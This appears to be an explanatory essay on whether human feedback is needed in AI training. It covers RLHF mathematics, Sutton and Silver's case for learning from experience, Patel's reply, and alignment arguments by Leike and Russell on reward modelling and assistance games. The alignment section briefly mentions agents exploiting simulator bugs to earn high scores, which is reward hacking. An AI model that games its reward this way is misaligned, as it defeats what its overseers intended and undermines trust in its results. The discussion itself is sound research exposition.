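# Human feedback in AI training: requirement or dispensable preference?

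## What human feedback in training is, and what is disputed

In AI training, human feedback means people's judgements of what a system produces or does, used to train it. For example, a person reads two answers from a chatbot and marks the better one, and training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers of that kind. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI credited the method when announcing ChatGPT in 2022, and the developers of Claude, Llama and many other language models have used versions of it since.

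People are no longer the only possible source of that signal. Another AI model can pick the better answer, and a short program can check the result when a maths problem has a known solution. This has led to a dispute over whether human judgement is a requirement for training capable systems, with lasting reasons behind it, or a preference that such systems can do without. Much of the disagreement depends on which human contribution someone wants to keep or remove, and people contribute at more points than the word "feedback" suggests.

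### Reinforcement learning, policy and reward

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, the training procedure shifts it towards actions that bring more reward. The rule the system follows at any point in training, called its policy, assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count somewhat less than immediate ones.

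Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as the simplest case of reinforcement learning. The thermostat observes the room temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random and the temperature swings widely, but after many rounds it settles on a sensible rule, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F. Nobody demonstrated the right behaviour or rated its choices, but a person did choose the target temperature and the two-degree margin.

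With a language model, the prompt serves as the situation, and the whole response counts as a single action that earns a single reward. No instrument measures whether a reply to someone panicking about tomorrow's presentation was a good one. RLHF is meant to fill that gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes the method as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference.

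### Five places where people enter training

The earliest human input is the text that a language model learns from. The model is first trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning and a critic of this approach, described language models in 2025 as "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" (quoted in Rogers's 2026 lecture slides). After this training, a model tends to continue a text rather than answer a question. When Lambert gives a strong model at this stage the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

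People write demonstrations, which are good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to respond by imitating them. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 system whose method others copied, used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, mainly written by people. Developers have since used language models to do much of this writing. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that Lambert helped to build, learned from about a million examples, most of them written by other language models.

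People then judge the model's outputs by saying which response is better or how good a response is. These judgements are human feedback in the strict sense.

People also design the tasks and the graders. They choose the maths problems, write the tests that code must pass, or draft the principles that an AI judge applies. The thermostat's two-degree band is an example of this kind of design choice.

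Last, people decide when to stop or change a run. Lambert describes teams that train a model at several learning rates (the size of each adjustment) and keep the saved version that does best on a held-out set of tests. Choices like this are not part of the reward, but they determine which of several possible systems is kept.

Taken literally, training "without human feedback" means only that people don't judge the model's outputs. Developers can now take a model trained only to predict text, give it maths problems with checkable answers, and use reinforcement learning until it reasons at length and scores higher on a range of tests. This process uses no human ratings or demonstrations, but it still depends on human writing and on problems that somebody selected, and engineers still watch the results. But according to Lambert, the final round of training for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model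 that made this method famous, combined automatic checks with reward models for general preferences.

Some proposals would remove human text and demonstrations as well as ratings. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin announce their firm's investment in a start-up whose system will have "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent would learn "in a world built to teach it", so task design would remain and become a larger job.

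### Feedback in training and approval in use

The phrase "human in the loop" usually refers to human involvement after an AI system has been trained. Axios identified three everyday meanings in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*: a person directs an AI assistant, the assistant hands over control at sensitive moments, or a person reviews the finished work. For example, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator switched into a "takeover mode" so that the user could enter passwords and payment details. A user who enters a card number this way approves an action but does not train the system.

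In human-in-the-loop training, by contrast, people's judgements or corrections steer what the system learns. Either arrangement can exist without the other. A game-playing program that learned with no human ratings could still need a person's permission for every move, and a chatbot shaped by tens of thousands of human comparisons can answer users with nobody watching. Whether a person should approve a drone strike or a bank transfer is therefore a separate question from how the underlying system should learn.

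In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) criticize a related confusion. They argue that many systems called "human-in-the-loop" are mislabeled, because a person runs the whole process and the AI only helps. They classify systems by who makes the decision. A video recommender that takes corrections from people counts as human-in-the-loop, because the recommender still chooses what to show next. They contrast this with a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury. Software points out the diabetes, and the physician may change the prescription or reply that acute pain matters more. She makes the decision, and her practice would exist without the software. They call this AI-in-the-loop, and they want evaluators to judge it by what happens to patients, not only by the software's accuracy.

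The paper is a conceptual proposal with no experiment, but its test is useful. By that test, RLHF is human-in-the-loop, because the model chooses its own words and people only guide it. However, the test does not separate training from use. Natarajan and colleagues also count fraud detection as human-in-the-loop, where software flags transactions and people confirm them, but the software may or may not learn from the confirmations. The dispute over training therefore also requires asking whether the person's response changes the system afterwards. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply is human feedback in this sense only if the developer trains on it.

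### RLHF, step by step

Developers start with a model already trained on text. They train it further on demonstrations until it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text. Then they have it, or several models, produce two or more responses to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, give two reasons to collect comparisons instead of more written answers. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct version to copy. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. When a person asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be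 out of date. The person preferred the second, longer answer, and that choice is one data point.

The next step turns a pile of such choices into a reward. Developers take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts words, and put in its place a layer that gives out one number. The result is the reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, r. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

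P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives 50%. A difference of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, 2 gives about 88%, and 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 105 and 104. The scale has no natural zero, so a score on its own does not show whether a response is good.

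Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under this formula. It does this by reducing a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), computed for each comparison. The loss is about 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below, which leads to a larger correction. The formula assumes that everyone judges by the same underlying scale, with some noise. Liu and colleagues stress that real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the reward.

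The final stage is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, generates responses to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. In the standard version, no person reads these responses as they are generated. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning stage then used 31,000 prompts, with only the reward model scoring the responses. Describing people as "in the loop" therefore overstates their involvement, since they judged a sample of responses and the reward model predicted their judgement of the rest. Developers can send new outputs back to people and repeat the cycle, as Meta did over five rounds for Llama 2.

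The reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that pursues its score without restraint will find the places where the estimate is wrong. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The training objective becomes:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward over prompts x and the policy's responses y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the response probabilities of the policy π have moved from those of the starting model π₀. The developers choose the number β, which sets how strongly this movement is penalised. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model. *Back to Basics* (2024), a study of the algorithms for this stage, calls the penalty crucial because optimising the reward without it makes the model's text less coherent.

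Liu and colleagues write out the exact solution to this objective. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equal probability and one of them scores higher by 1. The higher-scoring response becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other if β is 1, and about 7.4 times as likely if β is 0.5. A response that had zero probability in the starting model stays at zero. Real training only approximates this solution, but the solution shows how much RLHF depends on the human text and demonstrations used earlier in training, because the judgements reweight responses the model could already produce.

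Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, uses the same solution to adjust the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The comparisons still come from people, so a system trained without a reward model may have learned from just as many human judgements as one trained with a reward model.

### Other sources of the reward

With AI feedback, an AI model makes the comparisons instead of a person, often using written principles, and developers train on its choices as they would on human ones. Liu and colleagues describe this as replacing a human's probability of preferring A to B with an AI's, which leaves open how well the two agree.

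A verifiable reward comes from a program rather than a judge. The program checks, for example, whether the final answer matches the reference answer, the code passes its tests, or the proof is valid, and typically returns 1 or 0. This signal is much less noisy than an opinion, but on hard problems a policy may go a long time without receiving a 1.

In self-play, a system learns from games against copies of itself, and the result of each game supplies the reward. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go this way from scratch. According to TBPN Digest's *andrej karpathy weighs in on whether llms are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), AI researcher Andrej Karpathy doubts how widely the example applies, because Go is a closed game with fixed rules.

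The methods differ in which human contributions they keep:

| Method | Human text | Demonstrations | Who or what judges outputs | Tasks and graders | Stopping or changing a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | Yes | People, through a reward model | People | People |
| AI feedback | Yes | Yes, often machine-written | An AI model | People, including any written principles | People |
| Verifiable reward for a language model | Yes | Sometimes | A program | People choose problems and write checks | People |
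| Self-play from scratch | No | No | The rules of the game | People choose the game and code its rules | People |

The two right-hand columns barely change. AI systems can also take over parts of that work, such as writing test problems, but none of these methods requires them to.

### Three positions, and the charge of purism

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who helped to build AlphaZero, and Sutton expect that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning predominantly from their own experience. On this view, training should outgrow human judgement. Others hold that training cannot do without it, because the purpose is to produce something people want and their judgements are the evidence of what that is. A system that learned without them might become very good at the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues take a middle position, which keeps human judgement for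 the jobs that automatic checks cannot do. They argue that verifiable rewards are powerful where a checker exists but capture a narrow notion of quality and miss helpfulness, safety and tone, so these rewards complement RLHF rather than replace it.

Both outer positions can be accused of purism, meaning loyalty to a rule for its own sake. On one side, the rule is to exclude human input. Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, is the company behind "No pre-training. No imitation." Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company is valued at $5 billion and plans to reach superintelligence with the methods that worked for games. Sutton, who calls himself a classicist, has co-founded a company called Oak Lab. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder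 consider even synthetic data, which other models generate, "a big mistake".

The rule still has a practical reason behind it. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that Silver regards language models as fundamentally limited because they rest on human knowledge. This is a claim about performance, and results could refute it. Silver's paper with Sutton is also less strict than the investors' slogan. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a critical blog essay, notes that the paper keeps a top-level objective representing human goals, so that a little human guidance would direct much autonomous learning. The essay adds that the paper does not explain how this would work.

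A purist on the other side would insist on human judgement everywhere. Such a person might want people to grade arithmetic that a program can check, or refuse to let a machine do the grading whatever the evidence about cost or error. Technology executives come close to this when they publicly promise that there will, and must, always be humans in the loop, though they mostly mean that people will approve what a system does in use. Those who insist on human judgement can have reasons for it, above all that an automated checker tests only what somebody thought to put in it. They also tend to assume that people judge better than machines. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and a vice president at Amazon Web Services, told Axios that we are used to trusting humans, but "not all humans are trustworthy".

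## The case for learning from experience instead of human judgement

Sutton and Silver, the best-known proponents of training without human judgement, argue that even an honest and careful expert knows only what people have found out so far, and that a system trained on that knowledge will struggle to get past it. Sutton made the historical part of the argument in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released, and he and Silver applied it to human feedback in 2025.

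### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws a general rule from 70 years of AI research. His argument has roughly this form:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so much more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.
2. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems, and this helps in the short term.
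3. In the long run these systems stop improving, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
4. The breakthroughs come from an opposing approach, which puts the extra computation into search and learning.
5. Researchers should therefore build in general methods of discovery and leave out what people have already discovered.

Search here means working through many possible actions and their consequences, as a chess program does when it looks ahead. Learning means using data to adjust the system. Sutton singles out these two methods because they seem to keep improving however much computation they use.

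In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton uses a doubling of computing power every 18 months, which gives a hundredfold increase in ten years. At that rate, a hand-built trick that makes a program ten times more efficient gives the same gain as about five years of waiting. A researcher with a three-year project still has good reason to build the trick, but the field as a whole has less reason to, because the work takes time away from methods that scale.

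Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with self-play had similar success at Go. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, statistical methods that did much more computation beat methods that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers designed detectors for edges and other features by hand, but neural networks that learned their own features later performed much better.

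Sutton picked these cases, and he does not count those where built-in knowledge lasted. They also concern knowledge that researchers wrote into a program, not data that people produced. The speech systems that eventually won learned from what Sutton calls "huge training sets", which are recordings of people talking. His history therefore supports learning over hand-coding, but it does not settle whether a system should learn from human data.

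Sutton now treats large language models as both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They gained their abilities by using enormous amounts of computation to learn from the internet. But the internet is finite, and he expects that relying on it will eventually hold them back.

### Why judging in advance might limit a system

Silver and Sutton extend the argument about hand-coded knowledge to human data. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong system, or soon will. They describe progress from imitating human data alone as "demonstrably slowing", though they cite no measurement of the slowdown. They add that existing data cannot contain new theorems or technologies. An agent trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and more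 data from the same period would not have corrected it.

A shortage of text does not by itself count against human feedback, since people can always judge new outputs. Silver and Sutton make a separate argument against feedback, based on its timing. In ordinary RLHF, a rater scores a response before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and say it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater underrates.

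If most raters prefer strategy A because strategy B looks strange, the reward model will score A higher and training will steer the policy away from B, even if B works better. More training data of the same kind will only reinforce the error. AlphaZero's chess is a plausible example. Sutton, who plays chess, admires how it gives up pieces for a positional advantage whose benefit comes much later. A rater who judged each move by the pieces on the board would have trained AlphaZero not to make those sacrifices.

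It is less clear how low the ceiling is. Silver and Sutton also make a stronger version of the claim, that agents trained this way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". This does not follow from the weaker version, because the limit is what raters can recognise, and for some tasks they can recognise much better work than they can produce.

Silver and Sutton's remedy is the grounded reward, which measures the consequences of an action. A science agent working on stronger materials could use tensile strength from a simulator as its reward, and a language tutor could use the student's exam results. Silver and Sutton expect such signals to be plentiful, and they list error rates, energy consumption, profit, income and "likes" among their examples.

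People can supply grounded rewards too. In Silver and Sutton's cake example, an expert who reads a recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is prejudging it. Someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is giving a grounded reward, because the report measures a consequence. They welcome the eater's feedback and object only to the expert's, although both are human opinions. They also note that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience.

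By this standard, the same button on a chatbot can collect either kind of signal. It collects a prejudgement when an annotator picks the better of two recipes without cooking either, and experience when a user cooks one and marks it down after dinner. A developer who accepts the whole argument could therefore still collect a lot of human feedback, but it would come from users after they had tried the chatbot's answers.

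Waiting for consequences is riskier in medicine than in the cake example, because a bad cake does little harm. Silver and Sutton extend the comparison to medical treatment, where a patient's reported pain would replace an expert's opinion. But the expert gives that opinion before anyone takes the medicine. If the treatment is dangerous, a grounded reward arrives only after it has hurt someone.

### A reward that users can correct

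Using measured signals doesn't settle which one an agent should pursue. One answer is that the choice hardly matters if the only aim is intelligence. "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by Silver, Sutton and two co-authors, proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", a line Sutton quotes in his lecture slides. The reasoning is that achieving a simple goal in a complicated world takes many skills. For example, a squirrel that must keep finding nuts needs to see, climb, remember and outwit others.

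Even if the hypothesis is true, it explains how an agent might become capable, not what it should do. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked what the reward of a general agent would be, and Sutton replied that "the reward function is arbitrary": winning for a chess player, perhaps nuts for a squirrel. Silver and Sutton also accept that pursuing one fixed signal does not seem to produce an AI that users can direct, and they sketch a two-level scheme to address this.

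At the lower level, the agent learns by trial and error to increase a reward made from measured signals. At the upper level, feedback from the user adjusts how the reward combines those signals. Silver and Sutton describe the reward function as a neural network that takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment and gives out one number. A much simpler version for a user who asks to get fitter would be a weighted sum:

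r = w₁ · sleep + w₂ · steps − w₃ · resting heart rate

For any given weights, the agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward. The scheme then changes the weights so that the resulting policy satisfies the user more. Suppose the first weights make the reward depend almost entirely on step count. The agent recommends long walks late at night, the step count rises, and the user reports being exhausted. In response, the scheme raises the weight on sleep, and the agent resumes learning with the new reward.

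This scheme is still human-in-the-loop training, even though very few of its signals are human feedback. A wearable device that takes a reading every minute produces 10,080 readings a week, while the user might report satisfaction once. But the user's satisfaction is the top-level goal, and the measured signals matter only as a means to it. Silver and Sutton allow in a footnote that grounded human feedback could be seen as the agent's overall objective.

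It also resembles RLHF more than the contrast between "human data" and "experience" suggests. In both, a learned reward function extends a limited number of human judgements to a much larger amount of training. But an RLHF rater judges a response, while the fitness user judges how the past week went.

Silver and Sutton offer this as one possible approach and report no experiment with it. They do not estimate how many reports the upper level would need, or explain how it should work when consequences take years to appear. They say that people could correct a misaligned reward step by step, for instance if they become concerned that an agent is turning everything into paperclips, but concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Users would also have to notice the problem and correct it in time. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the proposal leaves the underlying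 alignment problem unsolved.

### Whether human data is a good place to start

The two-level scheme allows for starting with a language model. Silver and Sutton write of "building on today's strong foundations", and they cite DeepSeek's work, which applied reinforcement learning to a model already trained on text, as a sign that the transition may have begun. Speaking for himself later in 2025, Sutton was far less open to starting with a language model.

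His interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, proposed that imitation gives a system a good prior, or a reasonable first guess at how to approach a problem. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes earns a reward. If a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts, a thousand attempts will almost certainly include a success, whereas a network that starts by producing random text might never succeed.

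Sutton rejected the idea that learning to predict text gives a model a prior. A prior, he said, has to be a first guess about something, and a text-prediction model has no fact to check its guesses against. It learns to predict what a person would say next, not what the world will do in response, and its network does not change afterwards because of anything that happens in a conversation. In his view it also lacks a goal, because predicting the next word does not influence anything. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so the agent can test whatever people have told it.

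Patel argued that models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considered mathematics a special case because proving a theorem means working out the consequences of known rules, whereas an agent has to learn the rules of the physical world from the world itself.

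This reply weakens Sutton's objection that text prediction provides nothing to check a guess against. Reinforcement learning afterwards does provide it, at least wherever a checker exists, and the language model's guesses then become a prior in Sutton's sense. When Patel pressed him on why developers could not start with a language model and add experience later, Sutton agreed that this is not bad in principle, but said that "in fact, and in practice, it has always turned out to be bad."

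The two also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thought they begin by imitating the people around them. Sutton answered that nobody can show an infant which muscles to move, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Patel then cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic, which involves too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning a small addition to trial and error. How much weight imitation deserves depends on whether one wants to explain the abilities people share with other animals or those only people have, such as travelling to the moon.

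### Patel's reply

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that Sutton distinguishes too sharply between imitation and reinforcement learning (RL). He writes that imitation is "just short horizon RL". The model guesses one token (a word or part of a word), and its reward depends on how well it predicted the actual next token.

A little algebra supports him. Call the token that the human author wrote y*. Imitation adjusts the model in the direction ∇log π(y*), which raises the probability of that token. Now suppose the same model learns by trial and error, with a reward of 1 when it happens to produce y* and 0 otherwise. Its average adjustment is

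π(y*) · ∇log π(y*)

The average adjustment has the same direction as under imitation and differs only in size. If the model currently gives y* a one-in-a-million chance, the adjustment is a million times smaller, and almost every attempt gets no reward. A human example provides the correction at once, which makes imitation an efficient way to start. Sutton could fairly answer, though, that the reward in this calculation still measures agreement with a person.

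Patel grants that point but considers it secondary. He cares more about whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth later, and he thinks it obviously does. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that win Olympiad gold and write working applications, and he says they could not have done so from scratch. He borrows an analogy from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who compared human text to fossil fuel. The supply will run out, but no society could have gone from water wheels to solar panels without it.

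Patel judges that nobody could have done it from scratch, but nobody has shown that it is impossible, and he says himself that he is not an AI researcher. He agrees with Sutton that a method needing no initial knowledge will probably one day outperform the best systems trained on human data, and that today's models lack a way to keep learning after release. Their remaining disagreement is about how to get there. Patel thinks language models may well build the systems that replace them, while Sutton thinks language models are the wrong place to start.

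### Has it always turned out badly?

Sutton's claim about practice can be checked against cases that he and Silver cite. AlphaGo learned from human games and still became a superhuman player. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more, so humans wrote around 0.1% of the total. Silver and Sutton present AlphaProof as a success for learning from experience, but it also started from human knowledge and turned out well.

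A defender of Sutton could say that "bad" means "eventually overtaken". AlphaZero, which used no human games, would beat AlphaGo every time. Huang and Lin put the gain from removing them at more than 1,300 points on the Elo scale that ranks players, from about 3,700 to over 5,000. But as Patel pointed out to Sutton, AlphaZero also had a different architecture, so dropping the human games may not account for the whole gain. Being overtaken also suggests only that human games stop helping once self-play works well enough, which is how Patel reads the episode. It gives no reason to think AlphaGo's developers should have done without them in 2016.

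Sutton's own explanation concerns researchers more than data. He told Patel that people "get locked into the human knowledge approach", though he called this speculation. Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder at Oak Lab, makes a similar argument about the large AI companies. He says a new method would perform worse at first, and companies with a product to sell cannot accept that. Both may be right about today's industry, but the history of Go gives them little support, because Silver led the work on AlphaGo and then removed the human games from its successor himself.

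The word "always" is therefore too strong. It is more defensible to say that in games with fixed rules, methods that learned from experience eventually beat methods that relied on human knowledge. General-purpose systems have no such record yet, since no system trained without human data competes with language models across the range of things they do. Sutton seems aware of this. He told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that "there's nothing wrong with prior knowledge" and that AlphaZero's result "could have gone either way". Javed added that developers can do as much pre-training as they like, and that the real disagreement is over models that stop learning once people use them.

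### What people still build in

Other critics question whether the successful systems were free of human knowledge. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in "A Better Lesson" (2019), and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in "Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence" (2018), argue that the architectures and rules people give a system before it learns anything already contain such knowledge.

Sutton's essay includes an example of human knowledge built into a learning system. Modern vision networks, he writes, use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution means applying the same small detector to every part of an image, so a network that learns to spot an ear on the left can also spot one on the right. Engineers built this in because they knew that objects stay the same when they move. AlphaZero's designers likewise gave it the rules of each game and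 a procedure for searching through moves. Sutton concedes more than his critics need when he also credits people for generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. Where deep learning systems generalise well, he told Patel, "the researchers did it", by trying different designs until one worked.

The best reply is that built-in knowledge comes in degrees. Convolution assumes much less about the world than the hand-made feature detectors it replaced, and it works on both photographs of cats and scans of lungs. Sutton's conclusion allows for general methods like this, and researchers have continued to remove more specific built-in knowledge. AlphaZero planned with rules supplied by its programmers, but Silver and colleagues later built MuZero, which learned its own model of each game and planned with that.

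This reply defends a trend towards less built-in knowledge, which is all that *The Bitter Lesson* requires, but it does not defend the idea of a system with no human contribution. Brooks and Marcus also do not show that people need to rate a system's outputs, because an engineer who chooses convolution contributes human knowledge without judging any answers.

### Two companies, two kinds of experience

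Silver and Sutton have each started a company to test these ideas. Kahn (2026) broke the news of Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, in January in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. By late April, Silver had raised $1.1 billion without an established commercial product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing. It will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. In September, Kahn reported the arrival of six "cofounders", including Wojciech Czarnecki and Chris Apps, who worked with Silver on DeepMind's StarCraft program.

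Huang and Lin, who invested in Ineffable, write that its system could rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them. An agent with no human data might invent a language, but it could not work out that English speakers call a cake a "cake", because that is a fact about people. To be useful to people, it would have to learn from them at some stage. Silver and Sutton allow for this, since they count human contact as part of experience. As evidence that the approach works, Huang and Lin cite the Go programs and Silver's other systems at DeepMind, but no results from Ineffable itself.

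Sutton's Oak Lab is smaller and plans to hire slowly. It is named after his OaK (Options and Knowledge) architecture, which Uzwyshyn summarises from Sutton's 2025 lecture. An OaK agent forms features from its experience and sets itself subtasks based on them. It learns "options", or courses of action that extend over time, then learns models of what those options lead to and plans with the models. Similarly, a person planning a trip thinks about taking a flight without considering each muscle movement involved.

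The first obstacle is that neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable". His cure gives each connection in the network its own learning rate, so that most connections barely change when a new example arrives. It also adds new units with random weights throughout training, because a network otherwise loses the variety it started with. Sutton and colleagues published this second technique, continual backpropagation, in *Nature* before Oak Lab existed. He hopes to combine the two techniques over the next couple of years. Neither he nor Javed reported any results from Oak Lab in the Sequoia interview.

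The two companies seem to disagree about where experience should come from. Huang and Lin describe a purpose-built world for Ineffable's agent, which suggests simulation. Sutton and Javed believe no simulation can be good enough. Their big world hypothesis holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. A simulator is a small program, and an agent cannot learn from it what it leaves out, such as the wear in a robot's motors or what an investor is thinking.

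Their interviewer raised self-driving cars, which some companies have trained mainly in simulation, apparently with success. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulator. People compared it with real roads and corrected its errors, probably several times, and he wants the agent to do that work. He doesn't object to simulators that agents build themselves and correct as they go. According to The Decoder, Silver also wants his agents to have internal world models, so he and Javed may disagree only about the outer world in which training takes place.

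If Ineffable relies on constructed worlds, Javed's point applies to it, since its engineers would have to notice and fix whatever those worlds got wrong. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that earlier reinforcement learning agents never moved from simulations, with their closed problems and precise rewards, to the open-ended problems of reality. Learning directly from the world would avoid that gap, but the agent could then learn only as fast as real events unfold. AlphaZero could play another game whenever a processor was free, while a new drug, as Silver and Sutton note, still has to go through trials that nobody can complete overnight.

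## The case that human judgement cannot be removed

Silver and Sutton leave people at least the job of reporting whether they are satisfied. Those who consider human judgement indispensable give two separate arguments that this job is bigger and harder than it looks.

The argument from goals is that an AI system is meant to do something people want, and only people know what they want, so that information has to come from them. According to the argument from correction, whoever states the goal is likely to get part of it wrong, so people must be able to correct the system while its goals are still forming.

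Either argument could hold without the other. If someone managed to write down exactly what people want, the goal would have come from people, but nobody would need to correct it later. A program that counts craters on the moon may need a lot of correction in training, even though the number of craters doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

### Where the goal comes from

Unlike games, tasks such as answering emails and running a business don't come with a score. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, argue that the objective of such tasks is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions. They compare two kinds of surprising behaviour that no human would have recommended. In 2016 AlphaGo played move 37, which turned the game in its favour. Other agents have earned high scores by exploiting a bug in a simulator. Both behaviours earn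 a high reward, but people consider move 37 brilliant and the bug cheating because of what they wanted from each system, which the score doesn't include.

Their proposal, reward modelling, is the general form of RLHF, with the user giving feedback throughout training. It assumes that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. For instance, a person who would never have found move 37 can still see who won the game.

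Some outcomes are hard for anyone to judge, such as a long stretch of machine code or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. For these, Leike and colleagues suggest that agents trained on easier tasks should help the user evaluate the next agent. To judge a fantasy novel, for example, a user could rely on assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. The user does a smaller share of the evaluation as the chain of assistants grows, so Leike and colleagues' version of the argument from goals lets human judgement shrink a great deal, as long as it doesn't disappear. They leave open whether one agent's mistakes would grow into larger mistakes in the next.

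Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has summarised the argument in three principles, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) restates. Under these principles, a robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Behaviour includes everything people do, so a robot could follow all three principles without anyone rating its work.

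### Assistance games

Russell and three colleagues turned these ideas into mathematics. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game for two players, a human and a robot, in which only the human knows what counts as success. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It consists of:

- the possible states of the world, s, and the actions open to the human, aᴴ, and to the robot, aᴿ;
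- a rule giving the probability of each next state, T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ);
- a parameter θ that describes what the human wants, which the human knows and the robot does not;
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which is the same for both players;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

The players see the state of the world and each other's actions, but the robot never sees the reward, so it has to infer the reward's parameters, θ, from what the human does. It also doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. A robot that watches someone stumble towards the kitchen every morning should learn that she wants coffee without starting to want coffee itself.

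The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

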